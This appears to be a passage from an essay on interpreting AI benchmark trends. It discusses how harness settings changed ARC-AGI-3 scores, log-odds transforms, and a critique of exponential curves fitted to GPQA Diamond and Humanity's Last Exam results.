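ARC-AGI-3, in which models explore unfamiliar games, gives an extreme example. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which lets a model keep notes, and 99.9% with one that preserves its reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The difference is 6.4 in log-odds, which is more than the 5.2 that the ARC-AGI-2 record gained when it went from 3.0% to 84.6% in nine months.

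Claude Opus 5 held the ARC-AGI-3 record in July with 30.2%. A curve from that score rises by 1.4 in log-odds to Astra's lower score and by 7.7 to its higher one. Both scores are correct measurements of Astra, but comparing it with Opus 5 requires scores from the same harness.

OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* explains that the harness used for GPT-5.6 Sol had discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet accepts general settings that every customer can use but rejects harnesses built for the benchmark. His rule makes sense for measuring what customers can get from a model, but it doesn't make old and new scores comparable unless someone reruns the old models.

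### The argument from GPQA Diamond

In March 2026, the Substack post *Large language models are not improving exponentially* criticized four graphs by Ethan Mollick, a management professor at the Wharton School. Mollick had fitted exponential curves to benchmark scores and described AI as improving exponentially. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, scores in his graph ran from about 12% to 94%. His curve reached 100% at the end of 2025 and then went flat, and the eight latest models all scored below it. The post argues that a straight line would fit better and an S-curve better still. It concludes that the graph, if one trusts it, points to slowing logistic progress rather than accelerating exponential progress.

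The criticism of the curve is right. Accuracy can't grow exponentially for long, and eight misses in a row on the same side suggest a bad fit. The post makes the same point about GDPval, a test of professional work, where the exponential would have passed 100% within weeks. That graph has only five scores, so many other curves would also have fitted.

The post is wrong to infer how AI itself is growing from the shape of the scores. It treats the flattening as logistic growth with a plateau to come, but a logistic link produces the same flattening while ability rises steadily. The same trend can also be described as both logistic and exponential, because if accuracy follows a logistic curve over time, the odds of a right answer grow exponentially. Neither description shows whether ability is speeding up.

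The same graph can support the opposite conclusion. The post suggests that a straight line from 30% to 93% would fit the main models' scores. GPQA Diamond has four options per question, so guessing sets a floor of 25%. Corrected for that floor, the log-odds along the line rise by 0.9 in the third quarter of the period and by 1.4 in the last. On that scale, progress was accelerating as the scores approached the ceiling. This doesn't prove that AI accelerated either, because the figures near the top depend heavily on the assumed floor and ceiling.

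Ceilings matter less on Humanity's Last Exam, shown in another of the four graphs, where no model had reached 40%. By eye, a straight line fitted those nine scores about as well as the exponential did. This is better evidence for the post's view. Below 50%, steady growth in log-odds makes accuracy accelerate, so a straight line there means that growth in log-odds is slowing. Going from 10% to 20% adds 0.81 to the log-odds, while going from 30% to 40% adds only 0.44. Nine scores are too few to establish a slowdown, but a ceiling of 100% couldn't have caused it.

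The post also points out that newer models may score higher partly because they cost more to run. On Pencil Puzzle Bench, a collection of logic puzzles, GPT-5.4 cost $8.08 per attempt at its highest setting, while o3 cost $0.40. On a curve fitted to release dates, any gain from that extra spending appears as progress, whether the vertical axis is in points or log-odds.
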